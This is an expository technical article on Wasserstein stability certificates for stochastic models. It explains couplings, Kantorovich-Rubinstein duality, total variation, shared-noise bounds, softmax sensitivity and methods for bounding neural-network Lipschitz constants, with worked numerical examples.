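# Wasserstein stability certificates: bounding how far a model's outputs shift when its input changes slightly

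## What a Wasserstein stability certificate claims

Many models produce random outputs. A language model samples its next word from a list of probabilities, and an image-reconstruction model can produce many plausible pictures from one blurred measurement. Each input to such a *stochastic model* determines a probability distribution over outputs, and a small change to the input shifts that distribution. A Wasserstein stability certificate is a proved upper limit on the size of the shift, and it holds for every change to the input up to a stated size.

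The Wasserstein distance, which measures the shift, comes from the theory of optimal transport. If each distribution is a pile of earth with total mass 1, the distance is the smallest average distance the earth must move to turn the first pile into the second. Gaspard Monge posed the earth-moving problem in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich defined the distance in 1939 while working on the transport of goods. Roland Dobrushin, who had come across it in Leonid Vaserstein's work, named it after Vaserstein in 1970.

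Machine learning researchers want such limits because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the model's answer. Testing a model against known alterations doesn't show how it will respond to others. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model being robust and someone being able to prove it. A model can be hard to fool even if nobody can show that it is. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but its inputs may lie so near the decision boundary that the certificate covers only tiny perturbations.

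### The formula and its parts

Write M(x) for the distribution over outputs that the model gives on input x. A certificate at x, with constant L and radius ε, is the statement

for every x′ with d_in(x, x′) ≤ ε,  W1(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ Lε.

Here d_in is the *input metric*, the distance that determines which inputs count as close. For images it is often the Euclidean norm of the difference between their pixel values, which can be a poor guide to what matters in high-dimensional data. W1 is the Wasserstein distance between the two output distributions. It depends on the *output metric* d_out, a distance between two single outputs, such as the difference in km/h between two speeds. The person who writes the certificate chooses both metrics, and L has no meaning without them. For example, converting the speeds to metres per second divides L by 3.6 without changing the model's stability.

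L is a *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of output distance to input distance. Proofs often establish a slightly stronger bound than the formula requires, W1(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ L · d_in(x, x′), so halving the perturbation halves the bound. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) uses this form to define the continuity of a policy (a model that picks actions from states). An earlier paper on fairness, *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), imposed a Lipschitz condition on classifiers that assign each person a distribution over outcomes, so that similar people would face similar chances.

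A deterministic model assigns all the probability to one output, so the Wasserstein distance between its output distributions for two inputs is the distance between the two outputs. The certificate then reduces to the ordinary Lipschitz condition, d_out(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · d_in(x, x′), which Brau and colleagues use for neural networks.

### Couplings bound the shift from above

A *coupling* of two distributions is a joint distribution over pairs (Y, Y′) in which Y on its own follows the first distribution and Y′ on its own follows the second. These two *marginals* leave no freedom about how often each output occurs. The freedom lies in which outputs occur together. Each coupling has a cost, the expected distance between the two members of a pair, and W1 is the infimum of that cost:

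W1(μ, ν) = inf E[d_out(Y, Y′)], over all couplings of μ and ν.

Madras and Sezer (2010) recall in *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* that some coupling attains the infimum on any complete separable metric space, such as Euclidean space, so an optimal coupling exists.

A model might output a speed of 10 or 20 with equal chance, and 11 or 21 with equal chance after its input is perturbed. If the two runs draw their speeds independently, the pairs (10, 11), (10, 21), (20, 11) and (20, 21) are equally likely. Their distances are 1, 11, 9 and 1, so the expected distance is 5.5. If one coin toss instead decides both runs, with heads giving 10 and 11 and tails giving 20 and 21, the marginals are the same but the expected distance is 1.

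Each coupling in this example is determined by p, the probability of the pair (10, 11). The marginals fix the probability of (20, 21) at p and of each crossed pair at ½ − p, so the expected distance between paired values is 2p + 20(½ − p) = 10 − 18p. It falls from 10 at p = 0, through 5.5 at p = ¼ (the independent coupling), to 1 at p = ½.

Real models rarely allow this kind of enumeration, but a certificate does not require it. W1 is the infimum of the expected distance over all couplings, so the expected distance under any one coupling is a valid upper bound on W1. A poorly chosen coupling only makes the bound looser. *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity* (Aguirre, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to build rules for bounding the sensitivity of whole programs. *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025)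 applies it to two noisy training processes by giving both the same noise at every step, as in the coin toss above.

Aguirre and colleagues use the term *Kantorovich lifting* for extending a distance between single outputs to a distance between distributions. In *Generalized Kantorovich-Rubinstein Duality beyond Hausdorff and Kantorovich* (2025), Wild, Schröder and colleagues call the coupling form the Wasserstein lifting and reserve "Kantorovich lifting" for the dual form, which comes next.

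### Test functions bound it from below

How would anyone know that 1 is the best possible cost without listing every coupling? Take a function f that assigns a number to each output and is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that f(y) and f(y′) never differ by more than d_out(y, y′). Then for every coupling

|E f(Y) − E f(Y′)| ≤ E|f(Y) − f(Y′)| ≤ E[d_out(Y, Y′)].

The left side depends only on the two marginals, so a single test function gives a lower bound on the expected distance under every coupling. With f(y) = y, the two means are 15 and 16, so the lower bound is 1. The shared coin toss attains this bound and is therefore optimal.

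Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality states that the largest lower bound from test functions equals the smallest upper bound from couplings. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, state it as W1 being equal to the largest difference in expectation over all 1-Lipschitz functions. Wild and colleagues explain the theorem through freight. A coupling is a transport plan, and its cost is the average distance each unit of goods travels. A test function is a list of prices at which a contractor buys goods in one place and sells them in another, where the price difference between two places can't exceed the distance between them. The contractor's largest possible profit equals the cost of the cheapest plan. For distances closely related to W1, the two values can differ. Wild and colleagues give an example for the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the square root of the smallest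 expected squared distance. For a pair of two-point distributions, the coupling form is 1/√3, about 0.58, and the price form is at most 1/3.

A certificate needs only an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance, which a single coupling provides. A lower bound would show how much of the certified shift must actually occur, but a coupling cannot provide one. Aguirre and colleagues note that exact distances for many random processes remain unknown because good lower bounds are hard to find.

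### Total variation, and why it can disagree

*Total variation* (TV) is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. It is also a Wasserstein distance, with an output metric that is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for distinct ones. Under this metric, the expected distance between Y and Y′ under a coupling is the probability that they differ. Aguirre and colleagues show that the smallest such probability over all couplings is TV.

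In the speed example, TV is 1, its maximum, because the perturbed model never outputs a speed that the original model outputs. It would still be 1 if the speeds had moved by only a thousandth of a unit. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) write in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* that TV does not change with the metric on the underlying space, while the Wasserstein distance extends the geometry of that space to distributions over it.

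A second model always outputs 10 before the perturbation. Afterward, it outputs 10 with probability 99% and 110 with probability 1%. W1 is again 1, because 1% of the probability moves by 100 units of speed. TV is 0.01.

Two inequalities in Gibbs and Su relate W1 to TV. W1 is at most TV times the diameter of the output space, the largest distance between any two outputs. On a finite set of outputs, W1 is also at least TV times the smallest distance between distinct outputs. Both hold with equality for the 1% jump, because the only two speeds are 100 apart. Without a finite diameter, TV can shrink to zero while W1 does not, and without a positive minimum distance between outputs, the reverse can happen. Madras and Sezer give an example of each. In the first, a distribution puts probability 1/n on the number n and the rest on 0. Its TV from the point mass at 0 is 1/n, which vanishes as n grows,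 but W1 stays at 1. The second compares the density 1 + sin(2πnx) on the interval from 0 to 1 with the uniform density. The ripples get finer as n grows, so mass has less far to travel and W1 is only 1/(2πn), while TV stays at 1/π, about 0.32.

### What follows from a small W1

Duality turns a bound on W1 into a bound on averages. If a cost changes by at most K per unit of output, its expected value changes by at most K · Lε under any allowed perturbation. For example, if fuel cost changes by at most 3 cents per unit of speed, a W1 bound of 1 limits the change in expected fuel cost to 3 cents. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the same step to compare a learned simulator with the real environment. If the long-run value of a state is Lipschitz with constant L_v, the simulator's error in the expected value of the next state is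 at most L_v times the W1 distance between the real and simulated next-state distributions.

A bound on an average also limits how often large values occur. By Markov's inequality, under the optimal coupling,

P(d_out(Y, Y′) ≥ t) ≤ W1/t.

If the mass moves an average distance of 1, at most a twentieth of it can move 20 or more. The certificate therefore limits the probability of large changes in output, and this limit can be stated without reference to a coupling. Suppose the unperturbed model never outputs a speed above 20 and the certificate caps W1 at 1. Any speed of 40 or more after the perturbation must come from mass that moved at least 20, so the probability of such a speed is at most 5%. Gibbs and Su use the same inequality to bound the Prokhorov metric, another distance on distributions, by the square root of W1.

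The certificate limits how far a perturbation moves the output distribution, but not how much the model's output varies from run to run. The phrase "under the optimal coupling" matters here because the coupling is a device in the proof, and nothing in deployment makes two runs use the same random draw. If the first speed model receives the same input twice, W1 between the two output distributions is zero, yet two independent runs differ by 10 half of the time.

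### What does not follow

W1 is an average, so bounding it does not rule out rare large moves. The 1% jump to 110 passes any certificate that permits a shift of 1, and so would a jump to 1,010 with probability 0.1%. Bounding the worst move requires W∞, which minimises, over couplings, the largest distance that occurs with positive probability instead of the mean distance. The privacy analysis mentioned above bounds W∞ because its limit has to hold for every draw of the noise. Other measures distinguish the two speed models, although W1 does not.

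| | Every speed rises by 1 | 1% jump from 10 to 110 |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1 | 1 |
| W2 (root of the mean squared distance) | 1 | 10 |
| W∞ | 1 | 100 |
| TV | 1 | 0.01 |
| Largest change in the chance of exceeding any one threshold | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The last row matters when a downstream system compares the output with a limit. If an alarm sounds above 20.5, its probability in the first example goes from zero to one half, although the distribution has moved by only 1. The guarantee about averages does not apply because a threshold is a step function, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. TV does bound the change in the alarm's probability, but in this example the bound allows any change.

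A decision based on a model's outputs can change abruptly even when the outputs barely change. Brau and colleagues point out that no classifier with more than one answer can be Lipschitz in the strict sense, because the index of the highest score jumps at the boundary. Suppose a model gives class A a probability of 51% before a perturbation and 49% after it, with class B taking the rest. The TV distance is only 0.02, but the most probable class has changed. Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl (2023) give a continuous example in *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust*. They compute the distribution of an unknown quantity given a noisy observation, for observations from −0.05 to 0.05. The curve changes smoothly throughout, but the location of its highest point jumps. A certificate for the curve is correct but guarantees nothing about the peak's location, which may be all a user reads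 off. To protect a decision, the leading answer must also be far enough ahead that the certified shift cannot close the gap.

A stability certificate also doesn't show that a model is correct. A model that ignores its input has L = 0 and a perfect certificate. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a less obvious version of this point about certified classifiers. The input may already have been attacked, and if the model favors the wrong class by a large enough margin on that input, it will certify the wrong answer. They conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether an attack has taken place.

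### Near one input, or everywhere

The formula at the start is *local*. It fixes one input x and covers the ball of radius ε around it. It compares each perturbed input only with x, so two perturbed inputs in the ball may have output distributions as far apart as 2Lε. A *global* certificate holds with the same L for every pair of inputs. Altekrüger and colleagues prove an intermediate version for generative models that turn an observation and a random noise vector into an output. For each radius r, one constant works for all pairs of observations of norm at most r, provided the model's derivative with respect to the observation stays below that constant for every value of the noise.

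A global constant has to be large enough for the steepest part of the input space, even if no real data lie there. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes global bounds for neural networks as typically too loose to be informative, and local ones as tighter but NP-complete to compute exactly. However, local bounds can sometimes imply a global one. *Ricci curvature of Markov chains on metric spaces* gives the argument. Suppose that one constant L holds for every pair of points at most ε apart, and that any two points can be joined by a chain of such short steps whose lengths add up to the distance between them. Then, by the triangle inequality for W1, L holds for all pairs. A certificate at a single x is not enough, because the bound has to hold for every step in the chain.

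For classifiers, Cullen and colleagues define the local guarantee as giving the same prediction for x and any x′ within ε of it. No classifier that gives two answers on a connected input space can do this for *all* such pairs, because points on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close. The global definition therefore lets the model abstain, and the abstentions form a strip at least ε wide between the classes. A stochastic model doesn't need this strip because its probabilities can change gradually from one answer to the other.

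### One perturbed input, or a shifted population

The word "Wasserstein" also appears in certificates about something else. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, bound the loss of accuracy when the distribution of the *data* moves, for example because the light changes over a whole set of photographs. Their assumption is that W1 between the old and the new data distribution is at most ε, which limits the average perturbation and leaves single images free to move much further. (They mention a further use, in which the distance compares one image with its altered copy. There it serves as an input metric.)

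An attacker with a budget for the average change across inputs has more options than one with a fixed budget of the same size for each input. Bai and colleagues treat the fixed budget as the W∞ case and study attacks under a W2 budget. Under the W2 budget, an attacker can leave alone images the model already misclassifies and use the budget on images far from the decision boundary.

A global certificate with constant L also applies when the data distribution shifts by a Wasserstein distance of ε. The optimal coupling of the old and new distributions pairs old inputs with new ones, and the model's outputs can then be coupled on each pair. The expected output distance is at most L times the expected input distance, which is ε, so the overall distribution of outputs moves by at most Lε. A local certificate of radius ε does not guarantee this, because some inputs may have moved further than the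 ε it covers.

Kumar and colleagues add random noise to each input before it reaches the model, so that their bound doesn't depend on the network's Lipschitz constant, which they call extremely large for deep networks. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the input population shifts by an average Euclidean distance ε, their theorem limits the change in expected accuracy to erf(ε/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function. An average shift of σ/10 can therefore lower accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points, and a shift of σ by at most about 38.

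## Bounding one model's output shift by sharing its randomness

To produce a random output, a computer draws some random numbers and then runs an ordinary deterministic calculation on them. A stochastic model can therefore be written as G(x, z), where x is the input, z is the random draw and G is a fixed function. In an image generator, z might be the noise from which the picture starts. This form supplies a ready-made coupling: run the model on x and on x′ with the same z. Each run on its own still has the correct output distribution, so

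W1(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ E[d_out(G(x, z), G(x′, z))],

where the average is over z. This is the *shared-noise coupling*. To certify a single model call, one writes down G, checks that the distribution of z doesn't depend on x, and bounds the average on the right by L · d_in(x, x′).

It is easy to skip checking that the distribution of z doesn't depend on the input x. Suppose a model draws a number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ(x). That number can't serve as z, because its distribution changes with x. The shared draw has to be a standard normal ξ, which G then multiplies by σ(x).

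### From a derivative to a certificate

Altekrüger and colleagues prove the basic example, a bound for generative models, in their Lemma 1. If L_r bounds the derivative of G for all observations x of norm at most r and all values of z, then W1(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ L_r‖x − x′‖.

The proof begins with z fixed. Join x′ to x by the straight line x_t = x′ + t(x − x′), with t running from 0 to 1. Every point on the line has norm at most r, because a ball contains the segment between any two of its points. The change in G is the integral of its derivative along the line:

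G(x, z) − G(x′, z) = ∫₀¹ ∇ₓG(x_t, z)(x − x′) dt.

The derivative never exceeds L_r in norm, so the two outputs are at most L_r‖x − x′‖ apart. That holds for each z separately.

The proof then passes to distributions through duality. For any 1-Lipschitz test function f,

E f(G(x, z)) − E f(G(x′, z)) ≤ E‖G(x, z) − G(x′, z)‖ ≤ L_r‖x − x′‖,

and the largest possible left side is W1. Duality isn't really needed here. The middle expression is already the cost of the shared-noise coupling, which bounds W1 by definition. In fact the assumption gives more than the lemma claims. It limits the distance for every draw of z, so the same number also bounds W∞, the worst-case version of the distance. (Altekrüger and colleagues need only W1, as a step towards bounding a generator's error at a single observation.)

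### Noise without a largest value

Such an L_r exists if z stays within a closed, bounded set and the derivative is continuous, because the derivative then has a maximum, as Altekrüger and colleagues point out. But most generators use Gaussian noise, which can take arbitrarily large values, so the derivative may have no maximum. For example, if G(x, z) = xz, with x a single number and z standard normal, the derivative with respect to x is z, which has no upper limit.

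Their remedy is to truncate the Gaussian at some radius R, apply the lemma to the truncated noise, and add a term M for the error this introduces. The bound becomes L‖x − x′‖ + M, where M tends to zero as R grows. This has two drawbacks for a certificate. First, L is now the largest derivative for noise up to radius R, so increasing R to shrink M may also increase L. For the model xz, L equals R. Second, M doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation, so for a fixed R the bound stays above zero even when x and x′ coincide.

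Averaging over the noise before taking the maximum over inputs avoids both problems. Take the norm inside the integral above, then the expectation over z, and the result is

W1(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ ‖x − x′‖ · sup E‖∇ₓG(u, z)‖,

with the supremum over inputs u of norm at most r. For xz the average derivative is E|z| = √(2/π), about 0.80. This constant is exact when x and x′ are both positive, since the test function f(y) = |y| gives a matching lower bound. The price is that the certificate no longer covers W∞: a rare, very large z can still move the output a long way. A sample average over a thousand draws of z also isn't a proof, so the expectation needs a formula or a statistical confidence bound.

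### Generators that follow a flow

Many recent generators don't compute their output in one pass. They start from random noise and move it along a learned velocity field until it becomes a sample. Park, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Neural Operators through Diffusion Last Layer*, use such a generator to predict the solutions of physical equations, and they prove a stability bound for it. They assume that the velocity changes by at most L_c per unit of change in the input, and by at most L per unit of change in the current state. (Their version lets L vary over time.)

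Following two runs from the same starting noise shows where their bound comes from. The gap between the runs begins at zero. The different inputs push them apart at a rate of at most L_c‖c₁ − c₂‖, where c₁ and c₂ are the inputs, and the gap then feeds on itself, because runs in different states also have different velocities. Over one unit of time with constant L,

W2 ≤ L_c · ((e^L − 1)/L) · ‖c₁ − c₂‖.

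W1 never exceeds W2, so this is also a W1 certificate. The exponential weakens the bound as L grows. The factor in the middle is 1.7 for L = 1, about 29 for L = 5 and about 2,200 for L = 10. Park and colleagues present the result as a regularity property and warn that it does not guarantee that the generator's uncertainty is well calibrated.

### Deterministic and Gaussian outputs

For a deterministic model, G ignores z, so the shared-noise bound is exact and equals the distance between the two outputs. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* uses W1 for deterministic policies because the TV distance between their outputs could only be 0 or 1.

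Control policies often add Gaussian noise to a computed action. In state s the policy outputs μ(s) + σ(s)ξ, where ξ is a standard normal vector in m dimensions. If two states have means μ and μ′ and scales σ and σ′, sharing ξ makes the difference between the two actions

(μ − μ′) + (σ − σ′)ξ.

Its length is at most ‖μ − μ′‖ + |σ − σ′|‖ξ‖. The expected squared length of ξ is m, so by Jensen's inequality its expected length is at most √m, and

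W1 ≤ ‖μ − μ′‖ + √m|σ − σ′|.

Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use this argument in a longer proof about planning with learned simulators. The noise is unbounded, but they don't need to truncate it because the bound depends only on its average length. If μ and σ are Lipschitz in the state with constants L_μ and L_σ, the policy's Lipschitz constant is L_μ + √m L_σ. They also allow for clipping, since real actuators have limits and the software usually projects each action onto the permitted set. If that set is closed and convex, projection never increases a distance, so the bound still holds.

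How much does it give away? For W2 there is an exact formula to compare with. Two Gaussians with covariance matrices Σ and Σ′ satisfy

W2² = ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(Σ^½ Σ′ Σ^½)^½),

which reduces to ‖μ − μ′‖² + m(σ − σ′)² when each policy has a single scale. In that case the shared ξ is the best possible coupling for W2. The looseness in the W1 bound comes from adding two lengths that could be combined as the sides of a right triangle. Take m = 100, a change in mean of 0.3 and a change in scale of 0.04. The sum is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, but W2 is 0.5, and W1 can't be larger than that. As a test function, the distance from the narrower policy's mean gives a lower bound of about 0.4. So the simple bound overstates the shift by somewhere between 40% and 75%, and using the W2 formula instead costs nothing.

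The bound can be tightened more when each coordinate has its own scale. Fan and Ramadge multiply the largest change in scale by √m, but the square root of the sum of the squared changes is also valid. If only one of the 100 scales moves by 0.04, their version gives 0.4 and this one gives 0.04. When the noise is correlated across coordinates and the covariance matrices don't commute, sharing ξ is no longer optimal even for W2, so the bound still holds but is looser than necessary.

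### A small move with total variation near 1

Suppose a one-dimensional policy has a fixed σ of 0.01, and a perturbation shifts its mean by 0.1. With shared noise, every action moves by exactly 0.1, which is also the difference in means, so W1 = 0.1. But the shift is ten standard deviations, so the two distributions barely overlap. TV between two Gaussians with the same σ is 2Φ(|μ − μ′|/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Here are the TV values for the same shift of 0.1 at three noise levels.

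| σ | W1 | TV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9999994 |

The noise level has no effect on W1 but largely determines TV. The right choice between them depends on how the output is used. If the output is a steering angle, and a car that steers 0.1 degrees differently follows nearly the same path, then distance in degrees is the sensible output metric and a W1 certificate is appropriate. If the output triggers a threshold, like the speed alarm earlier, or is a label for which "close" has no meaning, the certificate needs TV. Getting a useful TV certificate for a nearly deterministic policy requires changing the policy, for instance by making it noisier, because a more careful analysis of the network won't help.

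For fixed σ, the formula implies that TV is at most |μ − μ′|/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4 times the shift in units of σ. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* includes, for completeness, a theorem on Gaussian policies that gets this dependence on σ backwards. Its constant is proportional to the covariance, so the bound tightens as the noise shrinks. The error comes from the proof's use of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. The proof multiplies by the covariance matrix where the formula for the divergence has the inverse of that matrix. In the last row of the table, this would put the divergence at no more than 0.000005, but the true value is 50. The theorem also relies on TV being no larger than the divergence, which is false in the first row, where TV is 0.04 and the divergence is 0.005.

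### Categories and the maximal coupling

A classifier or a language model picks one item from a list. A common way to sample is to lay the probabilities end to end on the interval from 0 to 1, draw a uniform random number z, and return the item whose segment contains it. Sharing z between the original and perturbed runs is a valid coupling, but it can make them disagree far more often than necessary. Suppose ten items each have probability 0.1, and a perturbation moves 0.01 from the first item to the last. All nine boundaries between segments slide by 0.01, so the two runs disagree 9% of the time, even though the total variation distance (TV) is only 0.01.

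The *maximal coupling* makes the two runs differ with probability exactly TV. If their distributions are p and q, the overlap at each item v is the smaller of p(v) and q(v), and the overlaps add up to 1 − TV. With probability 1 − TV, the coupling draws one item in proportion to the overlaps and gives it to both runs. Otherwise, it draws the first run's item in proportion to the excess of p over q, and the second run's in proportion to the excess of q over p. The runs differ only in this second case. Overlap and excess add up to p(v) in the first run and q(v) in the second, so each run keeps its own distribution. No coupling can make the runs differ less often, because both return v with probability at most the overlap at v, so they agree with probability at most 1 − TV.

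For example, if p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the overlap is 0.9. In the remaining 10% of cases, the first run returns the first item and the second run returns the third. If the items have a more informative metric than "same or different", this coupling still bounds W1 by 0.1 times the distance between those two items.

Whether sharing the uniform number is a poor choice also depends on the output metric. If the ten items are the numbers 1 to 10 and the distance is the ordinary difference, the shared draw moves the output by one step 9% of the time, while the maximal coupling moves it by nine steps 1% of the time. Both give an expected distance of 0.09, which is the minimum over all couplings.

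### Half the largest change in a logit

The maximal coupling turns the problem into one of bounding TV, and for most networks that means bounding the effect of the softmax. The network computes a score for each item, called a *logit*, and the softmax makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. If a perturbation changes the logits by amounts δ_v, then

TV(p, q) ≤ (max δ − min δ)/4 ≤ ½ max|δ_v|.

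Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove this, along with a slightly sharper version. Move the logits gradually, so that at time t each has changed by tδ_v, and let p_t be the probabilities at that moment. Differentiating the softmax gives

dp_t(v)/dt = p_t(v)(δ_v − δ̄_t),

where δ̄_t is the average of δ under p_t. An item gains probability only if its logit rises faster than average. TV is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, so it is at most half the integral over t of the average of |δ_v − δ̄_t|. That average deviation can't exceed the standard deviation, which in turn can't exceed half the range of δ. Half of a half gives the range divided by 4. The range is at most twice the largest absolute change, and this completes the proof.

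The bound is worth keeping in terms of the range, because adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the range nor the output probabilities. The sharper version replaces (max δ − min δ)/4 with its hyperbolic tangent, and two items are enough to attain it. If one logit rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the first item's probability can go from 0.269 to 0.731. TV is then 0.462, which equals tanh(½), while the simple bound gives 0.5. Sampling at temperature T divides the logits by T, so at T = 0.1 the simple bound is ten times larger. In the limit as T approaches zero, the model returns the top item, and no finite multiple of the logit change bounds TV.

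Published constants for this step vary widely, and any looseness in them carries over to the certificate. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) proves TV ≤ 2 max|δ_v|, which is four times the tight value. For m actions, *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* has a factor of m²/2, which is m² times the tight value (4 times for two actions and 100 times for ten). One factor of m comes from bounding every entry of the softmax's derivative matrix by 1 and adding up a column, although the column sums are at most ½. The other comes from converting between norms.

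*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) shows that the softmax has Lipschitz constant ½ in every ℓp norm, where much earlier work had assumed 1, and that ½ can't be improved. But the theorem measures the changes in logits and in probabilities with the same norm. In the maximum norm, it limits the change in any single probability. TV adds up the changes over all items, so converting that limit to a TV bound would bring back a factor of the vocabulary size. The result for the sum norm does give a TV bound, a quarter of the sum of the absolute logit changes, but the range bound is never worse than that.

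If no logit changes by more than L per unit of input distance, the model's output moves by at most L/2 in TV per unit. Finding L for a real network is the hard part, and even with an exact L the bound can be very loose. Wu and Xu compared the next-word distributions that one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, produces when different software runs the same weights. The bound held in all 7,000 comparisons, but the average TV was about 7% of the average bound. The bound depends on the largest logit change among 152,064 items, but nearly all the probability is on a few of them. *Taming Softmax at the Limits of Muon* (2026) gives a more extreme example with 32 items. Raising the logits of the middle 16 by 1 and lowering the rest by 1 gives a TV of about 0.004, against a bound of 0.5, because those 16 already held almost all the probability.

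### When the shared noise is the wrong noise

Suppose a model outputs z on input x and −z on input x′, with z standard normal. The two outputs have the same distribution because the standard normal is symmetric about zero, so the true shift is zero. The shared-noise bound is E|z − (−z)| = 2E|z|, about 1.6. Two independent runs would differ by about 1.13 on average, so here sharing the noise gives a looser bound than drawing it independently.

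One might hope that a smooth model rules this out. It doesn't. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normals and let

G(x, z) = z₁ cos x + z₂ sin x.

The output is standard normal for every x, so the best constant is L = 0. But the derivative with respect to x is also standard normal, with average absolute value 0.80, so the averaged derivative bound gives L = 0.80. Between x = 0 and x = π the output goes from z₁ to −z₁, as in the flipped example. Computing the derivative more carefully can't tighten the bound, because 0.80 is already the exact average and the whole gap between 0.80 and 0 comes from the coupling.

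Trained generators could well behave like this. The training loss that Altekrüger and colleagues consider compares the generator's output distribution for each observation with the correct one. The loss doesn't depend on which z leads to which output, so a network can change this pairing as the observation changes without any penalty. They argue that a generator that converges to the correct distributions should end up with a Lipschitz constant similar to that of those distributions. This is reasonable for the constant in W1, but it needn't hold for the derivative bound L_r, which a certificate would use.

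Pairing z with a different draw, T(z), can tighten the bound. Any map T that leaves the noise distribution unchanged gives a valid coupling, so W1 is at most the average distance between G(x, z) and G(x′, T(z)). For standard normal noise, T can be any rotation or reflection. Sending z to −z reduces the bound in the first example to zero, and rotating (z₁, z₂) by the angle x′ − x does the same in the second. When the output is a single real number, matching the two output distributions quantile by quantile (median with median, and so on) is always optimal for W1. In higher dimensions someone has to find T, and a large network may have no obvious symmetry to suggest one.

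## Computing the Lipschitz constant the bound needs

Once the random draw z is fixed, a stochastic model is a deterministic function of its input, usually a neural network in modern systems. The shared-noise bound requires a number L no smaller than the network's true Lipschitz constant, which is the largest norm its derivative reaches. Overestimating this constant makes the certificate weaker than it could be, but underestimating it may make the certificate false.

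*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) cites a proof that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so for large networks people use upper bounds instead.

### Multiplying the norms of the layers

A standard network alternates linear layers, which send x to Wx + b, with an activation function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A linear layer stretches the difference between two inputs by at most the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value, and ReLU never stretches a difference. The product of the spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and computing it takes only one norm per layer. A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so the combined constant is at most 1 plus the block's own. If fifty blocks with skip connections each have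 a constant of 1 on their own, the bound for the whole stack is 2^50, about 10^15.

The absolute value function shows where the slack in the product of layer norms comes from. A network can compute it as |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x), and the second adds the two neurons. Each layer has norm √2, so the product is 2, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Ten such blocks in a row still compute |x|, but the product of their layer norms is 1,024.

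The first layer turns every change in x into a change along the direction (1, −1). The second layer adds its inputs, so it stretches changes along (1, 1) the most and cancels changes along (1, −1). ReLU prevents complete cancellation by switching one neuron off, which leaves a slope of 1 or −1. The product is exact only when the changes that one layer stretches most come out along the direction that the next layer stretches most, and here those two directions are perpendicular.

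Luo and colleagues quote a calculation by Virmaux and Scaman for wide networks whose worst directions are random and independent. In these networks, each junction between layers makes the true constant smaller than the product of the layers' constants by a factor of about π, so for ten layers the product is about 30,000 times too large. This is only an illustration, because trained layers aren't independent. Virmaux and Scaman's own method, SeqLip, searches for the pattern of active neurons that best aligns the layers. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* that SeqLip's greedy search may miss the worst pattern and return a number below the true constant.

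The norms themselves can also come out too small. The usual method, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose until the vector points in the direction of greatest stretch. For a matrix that stretches one axis by 2 and leaves the other unchanged, starting from the vector (0.1, 1) gives estimates of 1.19, 1.78 and 1.98 after one, two and three rounds, all below the true value of 2. Underestimating the norm by 1% in each of 50 layers makes the product 39% too small, which inflates any safe perturbation size computed from it by 65%. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which works on the whole matrix and approaches the norm from above. It gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001 for the same matrix, so stopping early still gives an upper bound.

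The Lipschitz constant is also specific to the norm used to measure input changes. Fazlyab and colleagues note that converting a constant for the Euclidean norm into one for the norm that measures the largest change in any single coordinate can multiply it by the square root of the number of coordinates. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so the factor is about 55.

### Semidefinite programs

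A tighter bound has to keep track of how the neurons change together. For the absolute value this takes one line of algebra. Let the input change by δ, and let u and v be the resulting changes in relu(x) and relu(−x). ReLU's slope between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so u² ≤ uδ and v² ≤ −vδ. Adding twice the slack in each inequality gives

(u + v)² ≤ (u + v)² + 2(uδ − u²) + 2(−vδ − v²) = δ² − (u − v − δ)² ≤ δ².

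The output changes by at most |δ|, so the constant is 1. The proof depends on the multiplier 2. LipSDP, a method by Fazlyab and colleagues, searches for the best multiplier for each neuron by solving a semidefinite program. In this optimisation problem, a matrix built from the weights must have no positive eigenvalue.

Changing one sign gives the network relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is again 1. LipSDP returns 2, the same as the norm product. LipSDP's main weakness is that it lets each neuron's slope take any value from 0 to 1 independently, so it allows for both neurons being on together, even though exactly one is on at any nonzero input.

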